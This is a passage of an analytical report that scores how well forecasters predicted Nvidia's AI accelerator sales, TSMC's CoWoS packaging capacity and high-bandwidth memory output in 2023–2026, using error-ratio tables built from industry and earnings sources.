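Some of these errors come from comparing different things. Nvidia's compute revenue includes some whole servers, which cost about 38% more than the GPUs inside them. If Nvidia had sold only complete servers in fiscal 2025, the GPUs would still account for $74 billion of its $102.3 billion. That is more than Gartner forecast for all AI chips worldwide, even without counting those from Google, AMD or the makers of phone chips. Gartner's forecast was therefore too low, though it may have been off by less than the raw ratio of 1.5 suggests.

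The same correction cuts Nvidia's sales for 2025 from $161 billion to $117 billion. The June 2023 model's forecast would still be too low by a factor of 1.6. Nvidia's corrected sales alone would be 87% of AMD's December 2023 estimate, and other sellers would add to that total, so the estimate may have been about right for that year.

Higher prices explain much of the revenue growth in 2023 but little of it in 2024. In 2023 Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100, which cost at least twice as much. In 2024 they mostly bought more Hopper chips, and the price of an H100 was falling slowly. Revenue still grew 2.6-fold, so the number of chips must have more than doubled. TrendForce had forecast much slower growth for AI servers, at 22% a year from 2022 to 2026. After a 38% rise in 2023, that left only 17% a year for the rest of the period.

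Nvidia's revenue again seems to be growing much faster than its unit shipments in 2026. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast that Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs would grow about 26% this year. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in October was up 110%. If both figures are right, revenue per accelerator rose by about two-thirds, perhaps because Nvidia now sells entire racks that include networking and processors.

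Alternatively, 26% may be too low. Nvidia forecast that it would ship a total of 10 million Blackwell and Rubin accelerators by the end of 2026. It had shipped nearly 4 million by the end of 2025, which leaves about 6 million for 2026, compared with roughly 3.5 million in 2025. Falling Hopper sales would offset part of that increase, but nobody outside Nvidia yet knows how much.

### Forecasts that were too high

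The largest overestimate was for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Analysts had expected Nvidia's partners to ship 50,000–80,000 of these racks in 2025. Early that year, analysts cut the forecast to 25,000–35,000, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*.

Nvidia shipped roughly 3.5 million Blackwell accelerators in 2025, enough to fill about 49,000 racks of 72. The actual number of GB200 racks was lower, because many accelerators went into ordinary eight-GPU servers and some racks held the newer GB300. Even the bottom of the original range was therefore too high, and the middle of it, 65,000, was too high by at least a third. The reduced range would be right if between half and 70% of the accelerators ended up in GB200 racks, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the accelerator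 count.

Tom's Hardware did not know why the analysts had cut their forecast, but suggested that buyers might prefer servers with conventional x86 processors, lack the power and cooling for such dense racks, or be waiting for the GB300. In all three cases, Nvidia would sell its chips in another form or a few months later. This is consistent with Nvidia's revenue, which beat its guidance in the 2025 quarters that the table covers. The analysts' error about which product customers would receive in 2025 did not make forecasts of Nvidia's total sales too high.

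Rubin followed the same pattern in 2026. In April, TrendForce cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments for the year from 29% to 22%. It blamed the time needed to validate a new type of high-bandwidth memory, a change of networking hardware, much higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. It raised Blackwell's share from 61% to 71% and lowered its forecast for growth in total shipments only from 26.8% to about 26%. These changes imply a quarter fewer Rubin accelerators but less than 1% fewer accelerators overall. Computing power would fall by more, because a Rubin chip is faster than the Blackwell chip that replaces it.

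By November Nvidia was shipping Rubin racks to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called it "an explosive start" in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Neither source gives the number of racks shipped, so it is too early to say whether the 22% figure was right.

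Some new products sell better than forecast. The H100 was new in 2023, and its sales far exceeded expectations. In early 2024, AMD raised its forecast for that year's data-center GPU sales from $2 billion to over $3.5 billion because of demand for its new MI300X, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). The GB200 and Rubin forecasts were different because they depended on complete racks with new cooling, networking and power systems. GB200 and Rubin are only two cases, but they suggest caution about any forecast of how quickly customers will receive a redesigned rack.

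Omdia also overestimated shipments of servers of all kinds in the last quarter of 2023. It expected about 3.4 million, but companies shipped 2.8–2.9 million, an error ratio of 0.84. Customers seemed to be buying GPUs for AI instead of replacing their older servers.

### Supplier orders and the length of the forecast

The table lists the main forecasts by how far ahead they looked. For revenue forecasts more than one year ahead, the delivered amount includes only Nvidia's compute revenue, and the forecast for 2025 is the figure implied by steady growth.

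| Forecast | Horizon, years | Predicted | Delivered | Error ratio | Annualized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2023: growth in AI chips shipped in 2023 | 0.6 | 1.46-fold | about 1.4- to 1.7-fold or more | about 0.9–1.2 or more | horizon too short |
| Omdia, February 2024: Nvidia GPU revenue, 2024 | 0.9 | $87 billion | $102 billion | 1.18 | horizon too short |
| Analysts in DigiTimes: GB200 racks, 2025 | about 1 | 50,000–80,000 | under 49,000 | below 0.6–1.0 | below 0.6–1.0 |
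| Nvidia's reported plan, August 2023: H100s, 2024 | 1.4 | 1.5–2 million | perhaps 2.6 million, all Hoppers | 1.3–1.7 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Gartner, August 2023: AI chips, 2024 | 1.4 | $67 billion | $102 billion | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| AMD, December 2023: accelerators, 2025 | 2.1 | $134 billion | $161 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Gartner, August 2023: AI chips, 2025 | 2.4 | $81 billion | $161 billion | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| June 2023 model: AI computing chips, 2025 | 2.5 | $73 billion | $161 billion | 2.2 | 1.4 |
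| AMD, about December 2022: accelerators, 2025 | 3 | $67 billion | $161 billion | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Forecasts for the coming year had smaller errors, partly because they had less time to go wrong. Analysts who follow suppliers also have information that long-range forecasters lack. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) describes building a forecast from packaging and memory supply, customers' spending plans, data on buildings and power, and reports from server makers. In its deliberately exaggerated example, Nvidia places an order in March, books the revenue in July, and a cloud company rents out the finished servers in November, so an analyst who learns of the order early has months of notice.

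Gartner's forecast and the supply-chain report of Nvidia's plan both came out in August 2023 and covered the same year, so they can be compared fairly. The 1.5–2 million H100s in Nvidia's plan would sell for $40–70 billion at Epoch AI's 2023 prices. Gartner expected $67.1 billion in sales of all AI chips from all companies, including chips in phones. Anyone who believed the report had reason to think Gartner's number was too low. Nvidia's plan was also too low, so supplier information reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

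The longer forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. The table's two Gartner rows come from a single forecast, and three of its four multi-year forecasts for 2025 were made before the end of August 2023, when analysts had seen at most two quarters of the surge that followed ChatGPT. All three failed to predict that surge. AMD's estimate, made only a few months later in December 2023, has a much smaller annualized error. When a forecast was made may therefore matter as much as how far ahead it looks.

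Nvidia now orders supplies further ahead than it did in 2023. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Fortune, and secwatch.observer puts them at $390 billion by October. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would bring revenue to about $740 billion, and the goods would cost Nvidia roughly $210 billion at the gross margin it forecasts for the current quarter. The commitments may run for several years, but they are large enough to cover that cost if suppliers deliver and customers have data-center space with power for the racks.

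## Did forecasters foresee the growth of chip packaging capacity?

The earliest forecasts badly underestimated the growth of chip packaging capacity. At the end of 2025, TSMC could package about two and a half times as many wafers as an August 2023 forecast had expected from the entire industry. Forecasts for the end of 2025 improved greatly within a year, but most forecasts for the end of 2026 were again too low. TSMC does not publish its monthly CoWoS packaging capacity, so forecasts here are scored against other estimates. When an analyst asked about the 2026 plan in October 2025, TSMC's managers declined to give numbers, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

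### Why packaging ran short and how TSMC could expand it

CoWoS joins an accelerator's processor to its memory, so an accelerator designed for CoWoS can't be finished without it. When demand for accelerators surged in 2023, TSMC had little capacity to spare. Even at the end of that year, it could package only 13,000–16,000 wafers a month, according to the figures Epoch AI uses. Chen and Chen report in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* that TSMC gained some early capacity by converting a line built for InFO, an older packaging process that uses some of the same equipment. TSMC ordered few new machines at first because it didn't know whether the demand would last, and it placed large orders only when demand accelerated again.

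TSMC can add packaging lines faster than it can build wafer fabs. The wiring in a CoWoS package is much coarser than the circuits in a processor, so these lines don't need the most advanced lithography machines. Packaging equipment arrives seven to nine months after TSMC orders it, and TSMC can install it in existing buildings. In August 2024 TSMC bought a display-panel factory from Innolux, and by December the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times expected small-scale production there by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relays the newspaper's estimate that the building had room for 40,000–50,000 wafers a month. That was more than TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the time, though the newspaper expected other packaging processes to take some of the space.

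Packaging is also relatively cheap. TSMC's capital budget for the year is $60–64 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), with 70–80% for advanced wafer production and 10–20% for packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Managers said on the same call that a new leading-edge process takes more than five years to reach high-volume production, although that includes the time to invent it.

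TSMC had a total capacity of 16–17 million wafers in 2023 and planned for 17–18 million in 2025, according to its 2024 annual report. CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the total includes older processes with weak demand, but it shows why past growth in wafer production was a poor guide to growth in packaging capacity.

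### Forecasts for the end of 2025

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2025 was probably about 70,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses 65,000–75,000, based on figures from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) forecast the same range in January 2025, so Epoch's figure could be an old forecast that was still being repeated after the date had passed. Suppliers of packaging equipment are a better source because they know roughly what TSMC has installed. In July 2026 they put monthly capacity at 70,000 wafers in 2025 and a little over 30,000 in 2024, according to *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a DIGITIMES report republished by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

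TSMC's revenue offers a rough check. It rose 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* puts packaging's share of that revenue slightly above 10%, up from 7–9% in 2024. Packaging revenue therefore grew 1.5- to 2-fold, from $6–8 billion to a little over $12 billion. If CoWoS capacity rose steadily between Epoch AI's year-end figures, its average for the year roughly doubled. The two growth rates are compatible because packaging revenue also includes other processes, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 70,000 wafers a month from 80,000.

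The August 2023 forecast, from an unnamed third party in Bajarin's archive, put the industry's capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month, rising to 20,000–25,000 in the second half of 2024 and 25,000–30,000 in 2025. TSMC alone ended 2025 with 2.3–2.8 times the capacity forecast for the whole industry that year. Bajarin gives a range of 2.7–3.2 times, but that is based on a January 2025 model's projection of more than 80,000 wafers a month, which was too high.

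The forecast was too low by a factor of about two or more, depending on how one reads it. If it referred to average capacity during 2025, the factor is about 2. If it referred to capacity at the end of 2025, we should also count the packaging companies ASE and Amkor. In August 2024 DIGITIMES expected those two to reach 17,000 wafers a month by then, which would raise the factor to about 3.2.

Forecasts from the second half of 2024 were much closer. In August, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* attributed the 60,000 figure to industry sources, while DIGITIMES's research arm expected more than 65,000. DIGITIMES also predicted that worldwide demand for CoWoS and similar packaging would grow 113% in 2025.

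Some forecasts that autumn were too high. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) cites a figure of 80,000 from Money DJ, a Taiwanese financial news site. Around the same time, when capacity stood at 36,000, Wccftech reported that TSMC was aiming for 90,000 by the end of the following year. The error ratios in the table are based on an assumed true figure of 70,000.

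| Date of forecast | Source | Wafers a month, end of 2025 | Horizon, years | Error ratio | Annualized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Third party in Bajarin's archive | 25,000–30,000 | 2.4 | 2.3–2.8 | 1.4–1.5 |
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 60,000 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| August 2024 | DIGITIMES | over 65,000 | 1.4 | up to 1.08 | up to 1.05 |
| October 2024 | Money DJ | 80,000 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
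| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 70,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| January 2025 | SemiMedia | 65,000–75,000 | 1.0 | 0.93–1.08 | 0.93–1.08 |
| January 2025 | Model in Bajarin's archive | over 80,000 | 1.0 | below 0.88 | below 0.88 |
| August 2025 | Chen and Chen | 65,000–75,000 | 0.4 | 0.93–1.08 | horizon too short |

The errors shrank as the date approached, and nearly all of the improvement came between August 2023 and August 2024. Later forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no clear bias. Ratios between 0.93 and 1.07 can't count as errors, because the outcome is uncertain by that much.

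### Forecasts for the end of 2026

This outcome is still provisional. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites a June 2026 Economic Daily News report of estimates of 120,000–140,000 wafers a month for TSMC in 2026. The equipment makers said in July that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for the end of the year but would exceed 130,000. That month the bank Mizuho raised its figure from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). In September AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000, which the table uses as the outcome.

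| Date of forecast | Source | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Horizon, years | Error ratio | Annualized error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Chen and Shen | 70,000–80,000 | 2.4 | 1.6–1.9 | 1.2–1.3 |
| October 2024 | Money DJ | 140,000–150,000 | 2.2 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.94–0.97 |
| December 2024 | Commercial Times | 90,000 | 2.0 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| January 2025 | SemiMedia | 90,000–110,000 | 2.0 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.1–1.2 |
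| August 2025 | Chen and Chen | about 100,000 | 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.21 |

These errors shrank less smoothly. The typical forecast stayed near 100,000 from January to August 2025, so its annualized error grew as the target date approached. Forecasts made 1.4 years ahead did not improve after another year of watching TSMC expand. Those from August 2024 had error ratios of 1.17 or less, while one from August 2025 had a ratio of 1.30.

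Most of these forecasters expected the expansion to slow in its second year. Chen and Shen's sources expected capacity to grow by 17–33% in 2026, and Commercial Times expected 29%. The August 2023 forecast also showed growth slowing, to about 22% between late 2024 and 2025. Capacity actually grew by roughly 87% in 2025 and probably by about as much in 2026.

Equipment orders may explain the pattern. Chen and Chen report that suppliers' order books usually cover six months to a year. A forecaster who relies on those orders can predict next year's expansion fairly well, but the year after will look flat because TSMC hasn't ordered most of the machines yet. But in October 2024, Money DJ's sources said that TSMC had already given suppliers its equipment requirements for 2026 and placed orders. They had previously forecast 100,000–120,000 for 2026, also assuming that growth would slow, and they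 raised this to 140,000–150,000.

Money DJ and Wccftech both overestimated how much packaging capacity TSMC would add in 2025, but their forecasts for 2026 were close. Wccftech's forecast for 2026 was 130,000.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS packaging capacity from 100,000 to 120,000–130,000 wafers a month, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. The bank's analysts had learned that TSMC would add 20,000 wafers a month of 3-nanometer chip production for Nvidia's Rubin generation, and they concluded that it would need more packaging. Forecasters who work from chip production plans in this way can predict packaging growth before it appears in equipment orders.

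Longer forecasts look even more conservative. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (SemiMedia, February 2025) reported an expectation that TSMC would reach 150,000 wafers a month in 2028–2029. TSMC will probably pass that level in 2027. The equipment makers regard the target of about 200,000 for 2027 as a minimum, and market expectations are 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028, so current estimates of when TSMC will reach that level differ by about a year.

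Even a perfect wafer forecast would not give the number of accelerators, because that also depends on how many packages each wafer yields. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that few packages are lost to defects. But packages are getting larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. In October 2026 TSMC said it was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. It was also developing packages of nine and 14 reticles, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). A larger package usually holds more computing power, so the number of accelerators per wafer can fall while computing power per wafer rises.

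DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22 million. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to between 200,000 and 260,000 over the year, it could process 2.0–2.3 million wafers. Each wafer would then need to yield about 10 or 11 accelerators, which is physically plausible even for five-reticle packages. The shipment and capacity forecasts are therefore consistent, though both could be wrong.

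### TSMC's own growth statements

TSMC has given growth rates instead of capacities, usually as minimums, with the words "more than" or "over". Actual growth exceeded these minimums by a wide margin, so anyone who used them as forecasts would have been far too low.

In 2023 TSMC said it would more than double CoWoS capacity by the end of 2024. Capacity rose about 2.6-fold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024. In October 2024 TSMC said that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025. It grew about 1.9-fold in 2025, though the estimates are uncertain enough that it may have fully doubled. Over the two years, capacity grew 4.8-fold, more than the fourfold increase TSMC had forecast.

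The growth TSMC planned in May 2024 turned out to be much too low. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported that TSMC planned to grow capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which would more than quadruple it from its 2023 level. Three years of 60% growth would multiply capacity by 4.1 (1.6³), from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month to about 53,000–66,000 at the end of 2026. Current estimates for that date are 120,000–140,000, so the error ratio is about 2.2 and the annualized error 1.35. These estimates imply that capacity more than doubled every year on average. By the end of 2025, TSMC had probably already passed the level implied for the end of 2026. Shilov suspected at the time that quadrupling capacity might not be enough.

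In May 2026 TSMC said that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. The forecast can't be scored yet, and TSMC hasn't published its 2022 figure. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by about 19, so reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would require a starting point of about 10,600. That is consistent with a capacity of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Commercial Times gave a growth rate of 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, ending at 90,000, which implies a starting point of almost 18,000. Capacity would then have had to shrink in 2023, during the shortage, so at least one of the newspaper's figures must have been wrong or measured differently.

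TSMC plans for less demand than its customers report in total. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said in July 2026 that each customer honestly reports its own demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer is aggressive. If the reported demand turns out to be realistic, TSMC will have planned too little capacity.

### Did the shortage end after 2024?

The August 2023 forecaster also thought packaging was unlikely to remain a significant bottleneck after 2024, but the shortage continued. In October 2024 TSMC said that demand far exceeded supply even though capacity was doubling. A year later its managers said that capacity for both making and packaging chips was still very tight, and that they were trying to narrow the gap in 2026. In July 2026 Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

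Scarcity helps TSMC charge more, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests TSMC has considered doing so. But Wei also said he hoped a competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, would succeed and take over some of the work. TSMC earns most of its money from making wafers, so a shortage of packaging also reduces its sales.

TSMC built far more packaging capacity than the forecaster expected, but the forecaster also underestimated demand, and TSMC's customers still wanted more. Someone who had predicted capacity correctly in 2023 but held the same view of demand would have been even more confident that the shortage would end. A forecast of capacity alone therefore can't show whether packaging will limit the supply of accelerators. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, yet Epoch AI's figures suggest that packaging, along with memory, was still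 a main limit on accelerator production that year.

In August 2025 some people thought that TSMC had built too much packaging capacity. Chen and Chen described reports that CoWoS lines were running at only 60% of capacity. Supply-chain insiders suggested that either TSMC had expanded faster than demand or Nvidia and other customers had temporarily changed their orders. TSMC also seemed to be limiting its spending on new packaging equipment. If the reports were right, equipment orders would probably slow until new factories were ready.

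Utilization could have been that low briefly, but probably not for the whole year. Epoch AI puts the packaging supply for 2025's accelerators at 580,000–625,000 wafers, of which the four largest designers used over 90%. If Epoch is right about how many wafers those designers needed, supply would have to have been at least one and a half times as large for them to have used only 60% of it. No capacity estimate for 2025 comes close to that.

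By November, Chen and Chen's *TSMC ramps 3/2nm and CoWoS capacity amid 24-hour production push* was reporting a rapid expansion again. TSMC then exceeded its original plan for 2026 by about 20,000 wafers a month. An analyst who had read the August reports as the start of a glut would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

People are again predicting an end to the shortage. In June 2026, institutional investors quoted by Economic Daily News expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. Besides TSMC's own lines, they counted 50,000–60,000 wafers a month from other packaging companies, about three times the capacity DIGITIMES had expected ASE and Amkor to have at the end of 2025. TrendForce expects the severe shortage to start easing by 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to plan for a bottleneck until at least 2028.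 According to Chen, CoWoS was still scarce in September, and TSMC was reallocating capacity among customers as their orders shifted.

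## How well was high-bandwidth memory output predicted?

Forecasts made in 2023 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were much too low. Forecasts from late 2024 were closer, and HBM sales in 2025 were at most 40% above what Micron had predicted that autumn. For the wider memory market, Micron predicted quantities well, but analysts forecasting revenue did not foresee a very large rise in prices. A forecast in dollars is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators the memory can supply.

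### Bits, stacks, wafers and dollars

A forecast of HBM output can be right in one unit and wrong in another. HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, so its makers can count it in bits. Accelerator designers count stacks, because each package has room for a fixed number of them. Factory planners count wafers, and investors count dollars. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* therefore lists HBM type, layers per stack, stacks, bits and manufacturer separately.

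A forecast that gets total gigabytes right can still get the number of stacks wrong, partly because stacks vary in height. An eight-layer stack of HBM3E, the main generation in 2025, holds 24 gigabytes, and a 12-layer stack holds 36. Shipments of 24 million gigabytes could therefore be 1 million eight-layer stacks or about 667,000 12-layer stacks. A forecaster who assumed eight layers when makers shipped 12-layer stacks would overestimate the number of stacks by half.

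Taller stacks are also harder to make. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time and one bad layer ruins the stack, about 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of 12-layer stacks would.

Converting a forecast of HBM wafers into bits requires the trade ratio, the number of wafers HBM needs to produce as many bits as one wafer of ordinary DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) put the ratio at more than two, because an HBM3E die is about twice the size of an ordinary die with the same capacity and the complicated stacking also lowers yields. Three months later, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put it at about three. If the ratio was three, a forecast that had the right number of HBM wafers but used a ratio of two would have overestimated the bits by 50%. Micron expects the ratio to exceed four with HBM4E, two generations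 after HBM3E.

HBM's high price makes its share of DRAM revenue even larger than its share of wafers. In September 2025, analysts put the average price of Micron's HBM at almost four times that of its ordinary DRAM, according to S&P Global (2025). If HBM made up 6% of the industry's DRAM bits, it would use about 16% of the wafers and bring in about 20% of the revenue.

In the earliest forecast, from May 2023, TrendForce predicted that HBM demand would grow 58% that year and another 30% in 2024. It didn't name a unit, and the unit matters a lot. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) expected HBM's share of all DRAM bits to rise from 1.5% in 2023 to around 6% in 2025. Total DRAM bits grew about 44% over those two years, so under Micron's forecast HBM bits would have grown 5.8-fold, or 2.4-fold a year.

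If growth in 2024 was average, TrendForce's forecast growth factor for that year was too low by a factor of about 1.8. The error was probably larger, because HBM revenue grew faster in 2024 than in 2025. Revenue grew about 4.5-fold in 2024, from $4 billion to $18 billion, so the same forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.5 if measured against revenue.

### Micron's forecasts of the HBM market

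Micron has repeatedly told investors how large it expects the HBM market to become. The table uses Micron's December 2025 estimate of about $35 billion as the outcome for 2025. Most of the earlier forecasts were minimums, so the error ratios are upper limits.

| Date of statement | Market in 2025 | Market in 2028 | Year it reaches $100 billion | Error ratio for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | over $25 billion | not given | not given | up to 1.40 |
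| December 2024 | over $30 billion | $64 billion | by 2030 | up to 1.17 |
| March 2025 | over $35 billion | not given | not given | up to 1.00 |
| September 2025 | not given | not given | 2030 | not applicable |
| December 2025 | about $35 billion | about $100 billion | 2028 | used as outcome |
| June 2026 | not given | not given | 2027 | not applicable |

The September 2024 forecast had an annualized error of up to 1.3, about the same as the error in the 2023 multi-year forecasts of accelerator sales. The September 2024 forecast was too low, even though Micron benefits if the market looks large.

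Both the forecasts and the outcome come from Micron, so an independent check would help. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the four largest accelerator designers spent $32 billion on HBM in 2025. The estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the cost of their memory, is consistent with a $35 billion market. The 2024 figures match less well, since the designers spent about $12 billion in a market that Micron put at $18 billion. Either other buyers' share fell from a third to a tenth in a year, or one of the 2024 figures is inaccurate.

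Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the 2024 market at $16 billion. Growth from that figure to Micron's 2025 forecast of $30 billion would be 1.88-fold. Micron's later figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025 put actual growth at 1.94-fold. Its growth forecast was nearly right, and most of the error in its 2025 figure came from underestimating the market in 2024, the year then ending. Creative Strategies' *Micron Q3* reports that by June 2025 Micron described the $35 billion market as nearly double the previous year's.

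The increase from $25 billion to $35 billion probably came mostly from volume. Micron said in September 2024 that it had sold all its HBM for 2025 at agreed prices. If its competitors had done the same, the market could grow only if makers shipped more memory or a more expensive mix. At unchanged prices, HBM would have reached about 8% of DRAM bits in 2025 instead of 6%.

The long-range forecasts have changed more. In December 2024, Micron expected the high-bandwidth memory market to roughly double in 2025 and then grow by about 29% a year to 2028. Until at least September 2025, it still expected the market to reach $100 billion in 2030, according to Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Three months later, Micron moved that date to 2028 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). It now expects the market to exceed $100 billion in 2027, according to Quartr's *Micron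 Technology (MU) Q3 2026 Post Call earnings summary*.

Micron moved its forecast date for reaching $100 billion forward by three years in nine months. Reaching that level in 2027 would require growth of 69% a year from 2025. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, told Reuters in August 2025 that it expected growth of 30% a year until 2030, which would give about $59 billion in 2027. Neither forecast can be checked yet, and the newer one could be too high.

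### Samsung's delay and Micron's expansion

Chip designers test a new kind of memory before buying it in volume, a step called qualification. Samsung planned its HBM3E sales before Nvidia had qualified the product. In April 2024, Samsung told investors that it would more than triple its HBM supply that year. In July, it said HBM3E would make up about 60% of its HBM sales by the fourth quarter. By October, it had lowered that forecast to about 50% and acknowledged a delay with a major customer.

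Korean newspapers reported that Nvidia approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E in September 2025, about a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing its own. Samsung hasn't published how many stacks it planned to sell to Nvidia or how many it delivered, so we can't calculate an error ratio for its plan in units. The share of sales is a weak substitute because it can fall even when total sales rise.

SK Hynix was already Nvidia's main supplier and was best placed to fill the gap. Micron also expanded quickly from several hundred million dollars of HBM revenue in fiscal 2024, which matched its plan. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported quarterly HBM revenue of more than $1 billion, with shipments ahead of plan. Its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported that HBM revenue grew nearly 50% the next quarter and that Micron was shipping in high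 volume to four customers.

Analysts expected $2.1 billion in sales for the following quarter, according to S&P Global, or about 24% of an average quarter's sales in a $35 billion-a-year market. Since December 2023, Micron had aimed for its share of the HBM market to match its share of the overall DRAM market sometime in 2025. It kept that target, while Samsung's slipped.

Total HBM sales in 2025 exceeded both of Micron's 2024 forecasts despite Samsung's failure, much as Nvidia's revenue held up when its new racks were late. Sales might have been even higher if Samsung's product had been approved, because customers were short of HBM.

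Micron has also had delays, but in building factories. In March 2025 it expected its new Idaho factory to provide "meaningful DRAM output" starting in fiscal 2027, which ends around August 2027. By June it expected only the first wafers in the second half of calendar 2027, with customer qualification still to follow. It has since moved the first wafers up to mid-2027. Its next HBM generation has gone better. AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call* records the company's statement that 12-layer HBM4 output was growing twice as fast as 12-layer HBM3E output had.

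### What limited AI chip production in 2025

In March 2026, Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Its reason was that the four largest designers used over 90% of the supply of packaging and HBM but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic.

Epoch AI estimated what the designers used by starting from its counts of chips sold. It added chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in inventory, then converted the totals into components using each chip's die size, memory and package size. It allowed for defective parts at each step.

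Epoch AI estimated supply differently for each component. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from advanced processes by wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it used estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. For HBM, it used Micron's market figures. It shifted each time window earlier to cover when manufacturers made the parts for 2025's chips, which lowered the HBM supply estimate to about $31.6 billion. It then repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

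The conclusion about logic is convincing because it would hold even if the estimate were far off. If the four designers had used twice the estimated total of roughly 400,000 logic wafers, other buyers would still have had about three-quarters of the supply.

The HBM share is weaker evidence of a shortage because Epoch AI measures HBM supply by market value, which is roughly what makers sold. Accelerators are the main use for HBM, so their designers would account for most sales even if makers had plenty of unsold memory. The share also appears to be rough, since Somala's later spending estimate of $32 billion is slightly more than the entire supply in the March calculation. Either the two figures cover different periods or at least one is inaccurate.

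Micron's order book is better evidence of scarcity. By March 2024 the company had sold all its HBM for that year and allocated most of its 2025 supply. By December 2025 it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM. Sellers have reason to advertise scarcity, but Micron's customers confirmed it by committing to buy so far ahead.

In its later work on chip components, Epoch AI describes the supply of logic as tight since 2023, along with the other two inputs, so the designers could probably get more logic only if other buyers got less.

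### The wider memory market

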